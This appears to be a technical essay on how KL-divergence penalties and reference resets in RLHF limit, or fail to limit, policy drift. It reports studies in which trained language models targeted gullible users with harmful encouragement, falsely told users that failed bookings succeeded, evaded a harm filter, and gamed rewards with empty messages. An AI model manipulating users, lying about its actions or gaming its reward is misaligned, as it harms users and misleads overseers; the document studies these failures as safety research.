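With a KL divergence of one nat from the reference, a policy can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour to about 9.5%, and with 13.8 nats it can make the behaviour certain. Making a behaviour certain takes ln(1/p) nats, where p is its probability under the reference, so a behaviour 100 times rarer needs only 4.6 more nats.

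Under a KL penalty, a modest cut in β or a modest error in the reward model can make a rare behaviour the usual one. Suppose a behaviour appears in one in a million outputs of the reference policy and scores higher than all other outputs, which share the same score. If its advantage is 7β, the optimal policy produces it in 0.1% of outputs. At 13.8β the figure is 50%, and at 18β it is 98.5%.

These figures describe what the limit permits, but training may not find it. A learner that samples its own outputs would need a million samples, on average, to see a one-in-a-million behaviour once. Rare behaviours are easier to find if milder versions also score well, because training can then make the milder versions gradually more extreme.

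### Concentrating the change on a few users

RLHF penalties usually average the divergence over prompts. The optimal policy can then be found separately for each prompt, and it moves furthest from the reference where doing so raises proxy reward the most. If a behaviour raises proxy reward for only 2% of users, the optimal policy changes only its answers to those users.

A policy with a budget of 0.1 nats, averaged over all users, can concentrate it on 2% of them, which allows 5 nats for each, and leave its behaviour unchanged for the other 98%. Five nats is enough to raise a one-in-10,000 behaviour to 62% for those users, while spreading the same budget evenly would raise it to 2.3% for everyone. A behaviour that the reference policy shows in one conversation out of 148 could become certain for the 2%.

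Capping the divergence on each prompt would rule out this kind of concentration. Zhang and colleagues state the RLHF problem with such a cap, but the adjustable penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used controls only the average divergence across prompts.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found this kind of targeting in language models trained on simulated users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its answers from the user's point of view. The researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations good and the lowest-rated sixteenth bad. They then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individually labelled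 answers instead of pairs.

One of their settings was a therapy chatbot whose users were tempted by things like gambling, theft or drugs. Some users were "gameable": they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and their background notes implied that they were gullible or depended too much on it. The others rated such encouragement poorly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model learned to encourage them while still giving the rest appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not differ from the original model's.

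In follow-up tests, half of the users were gameable, and the researchers varied the cues that identified them. When the only cue was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, the model learned to target users faster than it had with notes about gullibility. When both groups began with identical messages, the model had to identify gameable users from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with other users.

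KTO measures the policy's log-ratios against a reference, and its coefficient β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to that reference. Williams and colleagues set β to 0.1 for most runs. In their pseudocode, they start each round from the latest policy but do not specify whether the reference is that policy or the original model. If the reference moves with the policy, the total divergence from the original can keep growing. In the comparison, they varied the share of gameable users rather than the divergence budget, so the results do not show how tight a limit would have prevented the targeting.

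An average limit on KL divergence would probably have to be very tight to stop a policy from exploiting a small group of users. Suppose the original model encouraged a gameable user once in 1,000 conversations. Making this certain for 2% of users would require a divergence of 6.9 nats for each of them, but only 0.14 nats averaged over all users.

Blocking one exploit can also lead the model to learn another. In a second setting, a booking tool always failed, and the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used a language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The trained model stopped lying about bookings, but it began steering users away from booking at all. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour.

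All of these users were simulated. Williams and colleagues argue only that a small minority of real users might give feedback of this kind, and targeting requires no more than that.

### How true reward changes with divergence

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true reward changes as a policy moves away from its reference. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with its "gold" scores. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these pairs, then trained policies to maximise the proxy scores.

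The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning, and d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling.

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score fell less. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it still held at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

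They expect the decline to come mainly from the reward model's failures on unfamiliar answers. As the policy's answers move away from the reward model's training data, proxy scores become less correlated with gold scores. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added penalties of different strengths, the gold score at a given divergence stayed the same. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference, so it worked much like stopping training early. The proxy score at a given divergence was higher with a penalty, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

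The penalty may still have been useful, since early stopping can prevent a decline. In Laidlaw and colleagues' later RLHF test, the typical policy trained with a KL penalty ended with much higher true reward than the typical policy trained without one. But if a penalty works only like early stopping, it doesn't direct the policy towards better changes within a given budget.

Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach a similar result. They conclude that KL is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimise a reward. Some changes increase divergence without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour greatly. A KL limit that is safe for one training method may therefore be too loose for another.

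*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's judgements of the answers replaced the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. Penalising answer length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but did not prevent the win rate from eventually declining and may have made the decline worse.

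### When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the policy had to move some distance before the gold score fell. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. They show that if X is heavy-tailed, a policy can gain a huge proxy reward with almost no divergence.

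A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the chance of a value above t falls more slowly, as t grows, than e^(−kt) for every k > 0. Extreme values are still rare, but much more common than under a normal distribution.

Their first theorem concerns a heavy-tailed reference distribution of rewards. For any target mean and any positive divergence budget, another distribution exists that exceeds the target and stays within the budget. To construct it, they raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t. These rewards alone then contribute at least c to the mean, however large t is. The divergence is roughly

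(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / P(reward > t)].

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases. The table uses c = 10 and compares a power-law tail, where the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, with an exponential tail, where that chance is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New share of outputs above t | Divergence with the power-law tail | Divergence with the exponential tail |
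|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 nats | 10.0 nats |

The formula for the optimal policy also fails when the upper tail is heavy. Z is then infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum, and however large β is, some policy gains more reward than the KL penalty subtracts.

The second theorem rules this out for light tails. A limit on divergence then also limits the mean reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the budget does. For a normally distributed reward, the largest possible gain is √(2·KL) standard deviations, or about 4.5 for a budget of 10 nats.

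The third theorem extends the first to language models. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, and the reward depends only on the finished text. One can therefore choose the desired distribution over whole texts and work out the token probabilities that produce it. By the chain rule, the token divergences add up to the same tiny total.

Together, these theorems cover the case where the true reward has light tails and the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed. As the divergence goes to zero, the proxy reward can grow without bound, but the true reward cannot exceed the reference policy's in the limit.

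The fourth theorem gives conditions under which a KL penalty works. If the error is independent of the true reward, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β falls towards zero. When the error and the true reward are both normally distributed, each increases in proportion to its variance. If the error's variance is four times that of the true reward, a fifth of the gain in proxy reward comes from true reward.

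These results are mainly about which policies exist. Kwa and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on training, which may never find the policies they construct. They are more worried about systems that hold the divergence at a fixed target. Once the proxy reward is large in such a system, a policy can make its few exploits more extreme and let ordinary answers get worse, with little effect on the total score.

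### Evidence on the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Pythia's scores on the random sequences and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. An outlier made Starling's scores on the random sequences harder to classify, but a standard estimate of tail thickness was consistent with a light tail.

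Random samples provide little information about extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's own texts. The Llama model was so unlikely to write this sequence that using it in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and, by these figures, raise the average reward by only about 0.019. The search found no way to gain much reward with little divergence, but it covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

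Light tails do not explain why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think it probably fell because errors depend on the true reward. The features that make a reward model overrate an answer may also make the answer worse. In their example, the error averages zero at every level of true reward but varies only when the true reward is close to average. Selecting for very high proxy scores then selects average answers with large errors, and the true reward doesn't improve.

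A language model with a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs, so its rewards cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

Designers can also bound the scores. If all scores lie within a range of width B, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average score to B × √(KL / 2), which is a tenth of the range at a KL of 0.02 nats. But bounding scores can create errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore very large gains and losses if its designers clipped its rewards.

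More recent work by Zhang and colleagues also reports that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavier tails, they raised the size of each proxy score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of answers but makes extreme scores far more influential. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the altered scores with a KL penalty, and used a stronger reward model to provide the gold score. As divergence grew, the gold score first rose and then collapsed, while the proxy score generally kept rising.

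*Best-of-Tails* (2026) treats the reward tail as varying between prompts, so a reward model could appear safe on average but not on a particular prompt. However, its rewards have a fixed maximum, and it uses "heavy tail" to mean that many answers score close to that maximum. Its measurements therefore do not test the condition in Kwa and colleagues' theorems.

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which increases faster when an output becomes many times more likely. Its order, here written k, controls how fast:

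D_k = [1/(k − 1)] × ln of the average of [π(y)/π₀(y)]^(k − 1) over outputs y drawn from π.

The Rényi divergence of order k becomes KL as k approaches 1. At k = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues applied to occupancies. Raising a one-in-a-million behaviour to 1% requires 0.08 nats of KL but 4.6 nats of Rényi divergence of order 2. With a budget of 1 nat, the behaviour can reach 9.5% under KL but only 0.13% under the order-2 divergence.

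A Rényi budget provably limits the gain in proxy reward, even for many heavy-tailed rewards. In experiments with Rényi orders from 2 to 10, the gold score typically rose and then levelled off. These runs used the same penalty coefficient as the KL runs, but Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so some of the improvement may have come from a stronger penalty. The proof also limits only the size of the proxy gain, and doesn't guarantee that the gain is real.

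### When the reference is an imitation

So far, we have assumed that the reference is acceptable. A language model's reference is usually a model trained to predict human text, so it only approximates the people whose behaviour the designers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a policy that stays close to such an imitation may not stay close to how those people behave.

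Part of the problem is that training an imitator reduces KL in only one direction. It minimises KL(trusted, imitator), which heavily penalises the imitator for ruling out things people do, but only lightly for allowing things they never do. If the imitator gives a probability of 0.001 to an action people never take, that adds only about 0.001 nats to KL(trusted, imitator). When the imitator is then used as the reference, a policy identical to it has zero divergence from the reference but infinite divergence from the trusted people.

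Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that could explain people's behaviour and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. For any program that predicts how people act, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until an unprecedented event occurs, then switches to maximising the reward. No amount of data from before the event can distinguish the two programs.

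The imitator must therefore assign the switch some probability, at least about 2^(−N) if describing the event, the reward and the search for a good policy takes N extra bits. A policy that makes the switch has a total divergence of at most about 0.69N nats from the imitator, however long it continues afterwards. If N were 20, this bound would be 13.9 nats, about the divergence needed to make a one-in-a-million behaviour certain.

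More training data can rule out a switch at an event that has already happened, but an agent can wait for one that hasn't. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A safe budget would therefore stay almost constant as the training data grew.

The ideal imitator cannot be computed, and the theorem does not directly cover neural networks. Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained to predict text. A policy played a teacher talking to a student, while the original Mixtral model wrote the student's replies and served as the reference. The reward was another model's rating of how positive those replies were. The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, but it was either too weak to stop a high-scoring strategy or so strong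 that the policy learned nothing. They then built a policy network that could not exceed a set KL budget for each 256-token conversation.

With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward, so a series of silent exchanges scored well. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages. After those, the reference model also gave empty messages high probability, so continuing added little divergence. Policies with a 10-nat budget used the same strategy with moderate success. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat policies' in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat policies' in 85%.

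With a KL budget of 10 nats, a policy can make a behaviour certain if the reference model produces it in at least one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers stay silent even that often in the conversations Mixtral was trained on. If they are right, the policies diverged further from the human data than from Mixtral, which was trained to imitate that data.

Longer conversations did not reduce the problem. The researchers kept the total budget the same, which lowered the average divergence per token. At a budget of 10 nats, empty messages were about as frequent as in shorter conversations, and at 20 nats they were more frequent. A policy can therefore change its behaviour completely while its average divergence per token stays low, if the divergence occurs near the start.

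The experiment supports the claim that a policy can use its budget to switch the reference into a simple, unusual pattern. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not confirm the theorem's further claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple to describe. They also used only a handful of runs, and left out one of the four 10-nat runs because its policy had learned too little.

An imitation can also fail in the opposite way. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied reference networks trained on demonstrations of tasks such as opening a door with a simulated robotic hand, in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. Each network predicts an average action and a spread around it. Away from the demonstrations, the predicted spread shrank almost to zero, so the reference was very confident about situations it had never seen.

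The penalty then becomes far too strong. If the policy's average action differs from the reference's by 0.1 and both have a spread of 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 nats. If both have a spread of 0.01, it is 50 nats. Such a strong penalty pulls the policy towards the reference's poor predictions and makes training unstable. Rudner and colleagues got better results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty increases away from its data. In the situations Cohen and colleagues describe, however, a wider spread lets the policy take unfamiliar actions while adding little to the divergence. The same budget can therefore be too loose or too tight, depending on how the reference behaves in new situations.

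### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the person for help with the remaining probability. For example, if one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives 0.5 and 0.5, the imitator uses 0.5 and 0.3 and asks for help 20% of the time.

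If the correct model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would, so any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person. An action the person would never take then has probability zero under the imitator, so no finite budget allows it. The designer can make the probability that the set keeps the correct model as high as they like, but a higher probability requires a larger set and leads to more requests for help.

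The requests become less frequent over time because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, but there can still be many of them. For example, a probability that fell as 1/t^0.4 would meet this condition and produce about 6,600 requests in the first million steps. The policy must also be allowed to stop and ask, since in some situations every available action may have probability zero.

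No one yet has a practical way to compute this imitator for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is strong reason to think it covers all the relevant possibilities. They also accept that a policy held this close to human behaviour might never perform as well as possible.

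## How does drift add up when the reference policy is reset?

A fixed reference limits what a policy can learn as well as how far it can go wrong. Some developers therefore reset the reference partway through training by replacing it with the current policy, which returns the measured divergence to zero. The policy can then end up much further from the original than one round of training would allow, even if every round stays within its limit.

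### Several rounds with the same reward

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference probability of each output by exp(r/β) and rescales, so if it becomes the next reference, the next optimum contains the same factor twice. After n rounds with the same reward,

π_n(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(n·r(y)/β),

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled to sum to one. A single run from the original with a penalty of β/n has exactly this optimum, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Five rounds at β = 0.3, for example, end where one run at 0.06 would end.

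The result assumes that every round converges to its optimum. If each round stops after making 80% of the intended change to every log-probability ratio, ten rounds have the same effect as eight full ones. Real networks may learn some changes faster than others, in which case the exponents would differ between outputs and no single β would describe the result. The equivalence applies only to the optima, and Ackermann and colleagues found that it did not explain how much true reward their policies reached.

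With enough rounds, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the outputs with the highest proxy score, just as it would with no penalty. Its KL divergence from the original policy approaches the negative log of the total probability that the original policy gave those outputs. A larger β only increases the number of rounds this takes.

### Rewards that change between rounds

Developers may retrain the reward model before each round. The exponents then add:

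π_n(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp{[r₁(y) + r₂(y) + … + r_n(y)]/β}.

This is the optimum of a single run on the average of the n rewards, again with a penalty of β/n. In *Leverage the Average*, Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect for learners that estimate the value of each action. A KL penalty makes such a learner implicitly average its successive estimates, which also averages their errors.

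Averaging over rounds helps less when the reward models' errors are correlated. Each model's reward is the true reward plus an error. If the errors are independent and average zero, then after 16 rounds the true part of the summed reward is 16 times as large as after one round, while the error is typically only four times as large. If every reward model makes the same mistake, both parts grow 16-fold and averaging doesn't reduce the error. If the errors of any two rounds have a correlation of 0.3, the typical error of the average stays at least about 55% as large as a single model's, however many rounds there are.

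*Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) requires less than independence of the errors in value estimates. They need only form a martingale difference sequence, meaning each averages zero given everything before it. The paper also proposes a larger penalty coefficient β in rounds with larger errors. Each round's reward is divided by that round's β in the exponent, so a larger β gives the round less weight.

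Errors may not cancel in practice. *StaQ* (2025) points out that deep reinforcement learning often reuses one network from round to round and trains it on overlapping data, which correlates the errors. Reward models for language models can have the same problem. If developers keep old comparisons in the training set and hire similar labellers each time, a preference for long answers will probably survive every retraining.

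Resets also preserve old mistakes after a later reward model has corrected them. Suppose β is 1 and a bad kind of answer is worth 1 less than the alternatives, but the first reward model rates it 2 higher. The first round raises the answer's log-odds by 2. An accurate reward model then lowers them by 1 per round, so the answer takes two more rounds to return to its original frequency. With a fixed reference, the second round would take the log-odds straight to 1 below their original value, because only the latest reward affects the result.

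The errors can also reinforce each other through response shift. Suppose the chatbot's users come to expect flattery, so each new reward model gives it a bonus of 1 + 0.2x, where x is flattery's total gain in log-odds so far. With β = 1, x settles at 1.25 if the reference stays fixed. If the reference is reset each round, x reaches 12.9 after seven rounds, and flattery rises from 0.1% of answers to 99.8%. With the same resets but no change in users' tastes, the bonus would have stayed at 1 and flattery would have reached 52%.

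### Why small divergences add up to a large one

Even the 52% comes from rounds that each look harmless. The table shows a behaviour that starts at 0.1% and gains one unit of log-odds per round. All divergences are KL(new, old), and the policy's other behaviours keep the same frequencies relative to one another.

| Round | Probability after the round | KL from the previous policy | KL from the original |
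|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.001 nats | 0.001 nats |
| 2 | 0.73% | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 5.2% | 0.019 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 12.9% | 0.044 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 28.8% | 0.087 | 1.39 |
| 7 | 52.3% | 0.122 | 2.92 |

Shifting the log-odds by one unit produces a KL divergence of at most 1/8 nat, whatever the starting probability. The divergences from seven such rounds can therefore total at most 0.875 nats, and here they total 0.28. The final policy is 2.9 nats from the original, which is more than three times the maximum total and more than ten times the actual total.

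KL divergence weights each change by how often the new policy produces the affected output. Every round multiplies the behaviour's odds by the same factor, about 2.7, but the early rounds add little divergence because the behaviour is still rare when they end. The divergence from the original policy weights all seven changes by the frequencies of the final policy, which shows the behaviour in half its outputs. A developer who monitors only the divergence from the latest reference would see 0.12 nats in the seventh round.

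Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between the first and last policies cannot exceed the sum of the distances between successive ones. Here the seven successive distances sum to 0.52, and the distance between the first and last policies is also 0.52 because every round moves the behaviour in the same direction.

The triangle inequality also applies to occupancy measures, so the bounds on visitation shift can be added across updates. Guaranteeing a total L1 shift below 0.2 over 1,000 updates this way requires a bound of at most 0.0002 per update. The chain-rule bound depends on the square root of the divergence, so at γ = 0.99 the mean KL per update would have to stay below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats.

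In general, the sizes of the individual steps do not bound the total KL divergence from the starting policy. For example, one step of 0.01 nats can raise an event's probability from almost zero (e⁻¹⁰⁰ × 0.01%) to 0.01%. A second step of the same size can raise it to 0.37%, and the policy is then 0.38 nats from where it began. Even if both steps stay at 0.01 nats, the total can grow without limit as the intermediate probability shrinks.

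*Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for normal distributions in any number of dimensions, two small steps of ε nats each can add up to a KL divergence of at most about 4ε nats. The exact maximum is 0.043 nats for two steps of 0.01 nats, and 8.1 nats for two steps of 1 nat. An earlier bound, which researchers had used to extend a safety guarantee from one update to several, allowed about 8ε for small steps.

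### Step limits as continual resets

Limiting how far each update can move the policy amounts to resetting the reference to the current policy at every update. If the limit is a KL penalty, each update multiplies the current policy's probabilities by exp(r/τ) and rescales them to sum to 1, where r is the reward and τ is the penalty per nat of KL divergence. The exponents therefore add across updates. A hard cap on the KL divergence of each update has the same effect, with a τ that depends on the cap.

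This method is called policy mirror descent, and the developers of the language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 used a variant of it. Instead of calculating the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, they estimate it from the average reward, as *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) describes. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in a post that this estimate adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. This makes the updates smaller than the formula suggests, but they are still measured from the current policy.

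Total drift depends on whether the steps point the same way. Suppose a policy draws its action from a normal distribution with variance 1, and training moves only the mean. The KL divergence between two such policies is half the squared distance between their means, so a limit of 0.01 nats per step lets the mean move by up to 0.141 each time. A hundred steps of that size in one direction move the mean by 14.1, and the divergence from the starting policy reaches 100 nats. If the steps point in random, independent directions, they mostly cancel, and the average divergence after 100 steps is 1 nat.

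In general, after n steps of δ nats each, the policy is n²δ nats from its starting point if the steps all point in the same direction, and nδ nats away on average if their directions are random. Even a small component in a common direction eventually accounts for most of the divergence. Suppose each step is 0.01 nats, with a tenth of its length in a constant direction and the rest in random directions. After 100 steps, the average divergence is 2 nats, compared with 1 nat for purely random steps. After 1,000 steps, it is 110 nats, compared with 10.

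Training on a steady reward resembles the aligned case. If the proxy reward rises in proportion to the action, policy mirror descent moves the policy's mean by the same amount in the same direction at every update. If the reward has a peak, the updates get smaller as the mean approaches it, however far the peak is from the original policy.

### Keeping part of the original reference

A compromise is to reset the reference only partly. The new reference can be a geometric mixture of the original policy, with weight a, and the current policy, with weight 1 − a:

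π_ref(y) ∝ π₀(y)^a × π_t(y)^(1−a).

A geometric mixture of two policies averages their log-probabilities instead of their probabilities, so an output that is rare in either policy stays unlikely in the mixture. With equal weights, a behaviour with probability 0.1% in one policy and 50% in the other has probability 3.1% in the mixture after normalization, whereas an ordinary average would give it 25%.

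To see where repeated rounds lead, write the policy after t rounds as π₀ multiplied by exp(c_t·r/β) and rescaled. The partial reset keeps a fraction 1 − a of the old exponent, and the new round adds one more unit, so

c_(t+1) = (1 − a)c_t + 1.

Starting from zero, c after n rounds is [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ]/a, which approaches 1/a. The policy therefore converges to π₀ × exp(r/(aβ)), rescaled, which is the optimum of a single run from the original policy with a penalty of aβ. With a = 0.1, the policy drifts no further than it would in ten full rounds, and the exponent reaches 90% of its limit after 22 rounds.

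The table applies this to the behaviour that starts at 0.1% and gains one unit of log-odds in a single round.

| Weight on the original | Equivalent single penalty | Eventual probability | Eventual KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed reference) | β | 0.27% | 0.001 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.5β | 0.73% | 0.008 |
| 0.25 | 0.25β | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.1β | 95.7% | 6.4 |
| 0 (full reset) | none | 100% | 6.9 |

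A partial reset guarantees a limit on total drift, but the limit can be very loose. Reducing the weight from 0.25 to 0.1 makes the behaviour almost certain.

When the rewards change between rounds, a partial reset also reduces the weight of each old reward by a fraction a every round, so the effect of a corrected mistake fades. With a = 0.1 and independent errors of equal size, the policy eventually follows a reward signal as reliable as the average of 19 separate reward models, though errors shared across the rewards still don't cancel.

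A partial reset can also contain the flattery feedback if the original's weight, a, is above 0.2. The bonus in that example grew by 0.2 for each unit of accumulated log-odds, so with a smaller a, the gain per round outpaces the forgetting. At a = 0.5, the total gain settles at 3.3 and flattery at 2.7% of answers. At a = 0.1, the gain still runs away, but more slowly than with full resets.

### The dual-KL method

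The same update arises from an objective with two penalties. He and colleagues argue that an ordinary penalty and a separate step limit confine the policy too tightly, and propose maximising

E[A] − β × [a·KL(π, π₀) + (1 − a)·KL(π, π_t)],

where A is the advantage of an answer, meaning its reward minus the average reward for that prompt. They prove that this is equivalent to a single penalty of β towards the geometric mixture of π₀ and π_t. Its exact solution is the partial reset just described, and subtracting the average reward makes no difference once the probabilities are rescaled. For a fixed reward, the drift therefore converges to that of an ordinary penalty of aβ. In some of their runs a was 0.1 and β was 0.05, which gives 0.005.

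He and colleagues argue that the moving reference gives more support to high-reward answers as training proceeds. This is true of each update, but a weaker ordinary penalty has the same final optimum. Any advantage must therefore come from the sequence of updates, each of which needs only a modest change from a policy that has just supplied fresh samples. At a = 0, the objective limits only the size of each step, and He and colleagues report reward hacking in the form of needlessly long answers.

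Their algorithm, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression, follows the exact solution only approximately. It samples answers from the current policy and trains the next policy to imitate them, with a weight of

[π₀(y)/π_t(y)]^a × exp(A(y)/β).

Answers that have become much more common than they were under the original policy get less weight. He and colleagues cap the product of the two factors so that a few samples don't dominate the update, and divide the advantages by their standard deviation in each batch. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the effective penalty. If the policy's scores become more uniform and the standard deviation halves, the same difference in reward counts twice as much, and the limit in terms of the original reward loosens from aβ to aβ/2.

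Reported divergence can understate drift from the original model. When He and colleagues compare the reward and divergence of different methods, they report the interpolated divergence that their objective penalises. This is a weighted sum of the policy's divergences from the original model and from the current policy. Once the policy has settled, the second divergence is zero, so the sum is just the divergence from the original model multiplied by its weight, *a*. With *a* = 0.1, a reported value of 1 nat would mean that the policy is 10 nats from the original model.

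### Precedents from games

Methods that learn from preferences between pairs of answers already used the mixed reference. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a policy competes against a mixture of itself and the original, and each update starts from that mixture. The paper proves that the policy converges to the equilibrium of a game in which both players are penalized for moving away from the original. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) extends the idea to conversations. Its mixture gives the original a weight of ηα, where η is the step size, and its updates correspond to β = 1/η. Multiplying this weight by β gives α, so by the argument above the step size does not affect the final drift.

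Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues introduced in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022), has one penalty with coefficient α towards a fixed policy, called the magnet, and another with coefficient 1/η towards the current policy. According to *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023), the update multiplies the current policy by exp(ηq), where q is the estimated value of each action, and by the magnet to the power ηα, then raises the result to the power 1/(1 + αη) and rescales it. Setting the new policy equal to the old one and solving gives the magnet multiplied by exp(q/α) and rescaled, which does not depend on η. The penalty towards the current policy therefore controls how fast the policy moves, but only the penalty towards the magnet limits how far it eventually goes.

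In a game, q changes as the other players respond, so convergence is harder to prove than with a fixed reward. Ordinary mirror descent can behave chaotically even in rock-paper-scissors, and the pull towards the magnet damps its cycles. With a fixed magnet, the method converges in two-player zero-sum games to a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better actions but still sometimes choose worse ones. *NashDreamer* (2026) states that there are no known convergence results for magnetic mirror descent when the magnet is switched during training. Resetting the reference switches the magnet, so the fixed-magnet guarantees don't carry over to a policy that keeps resetting its reference while users respond to it.

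### Slowly averaged references

Instead of resetting the reference all at once, developers can let it trail behind the policy. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, use an exponential moving average of the network's parameters, which they update by

new average = η × old average + (1 − η) × current parameters.

The recommended setting is η = 0.99, with an update every ten training steps. Averaging the parameters is the same as taking a geometric mixture when the policy is described by log-odds or by the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance, but only approximately the same for a neural network.

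Unlike in the dual-KL method, the original policy's share of the average shrinks. After 1,000 updates at η = 0.99, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so almost nothing pulls the policy back towards its starting point.

Zhang and Ba analyse the lag, which is the gap between the policy's parameters and their average. Let s be the step that the reward alone would cause at each update, and let c be the fraction of the lag that the penalty removes. Under a steady reward gradient, with the average updated at every step, the lag settles at

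s / (1 − η + c).

The lag between the policy and its average settles smoothly if c is at most η and with oscillations if c is between η and 1 + η. If c is above 1 + η, the oscillations grow and training becomes unstable. Even when the lag is stable, the policy and its average can keep moving together, at a speed of (1 − η) times the lag.

For the normal distribution with variance 1, let s and c both be 0.01. With a fixed reference, the mean would stop at a distance of 1, where the divergence is 0.5 nats. With an averaged reference at η = 0.99, the lag between the policy's mean and the reference's settles at 0.5, so the divergence from the reference never exceeds 0.125 nats. But the divergence from the original policy still reaches 13.8 nats after 1,000 updates and 52.5 nats after 2,000.

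## What have experiments with reset references found?

Developers reset references mainly because long training runs can stop improving. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes this in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following with rewards that programs could check. As training went on, the KL term could come to dominate the loss, and the policy changed less and less. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same reason for the resets in ProRL, a related 2025 recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning.

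### Resets in long training runs

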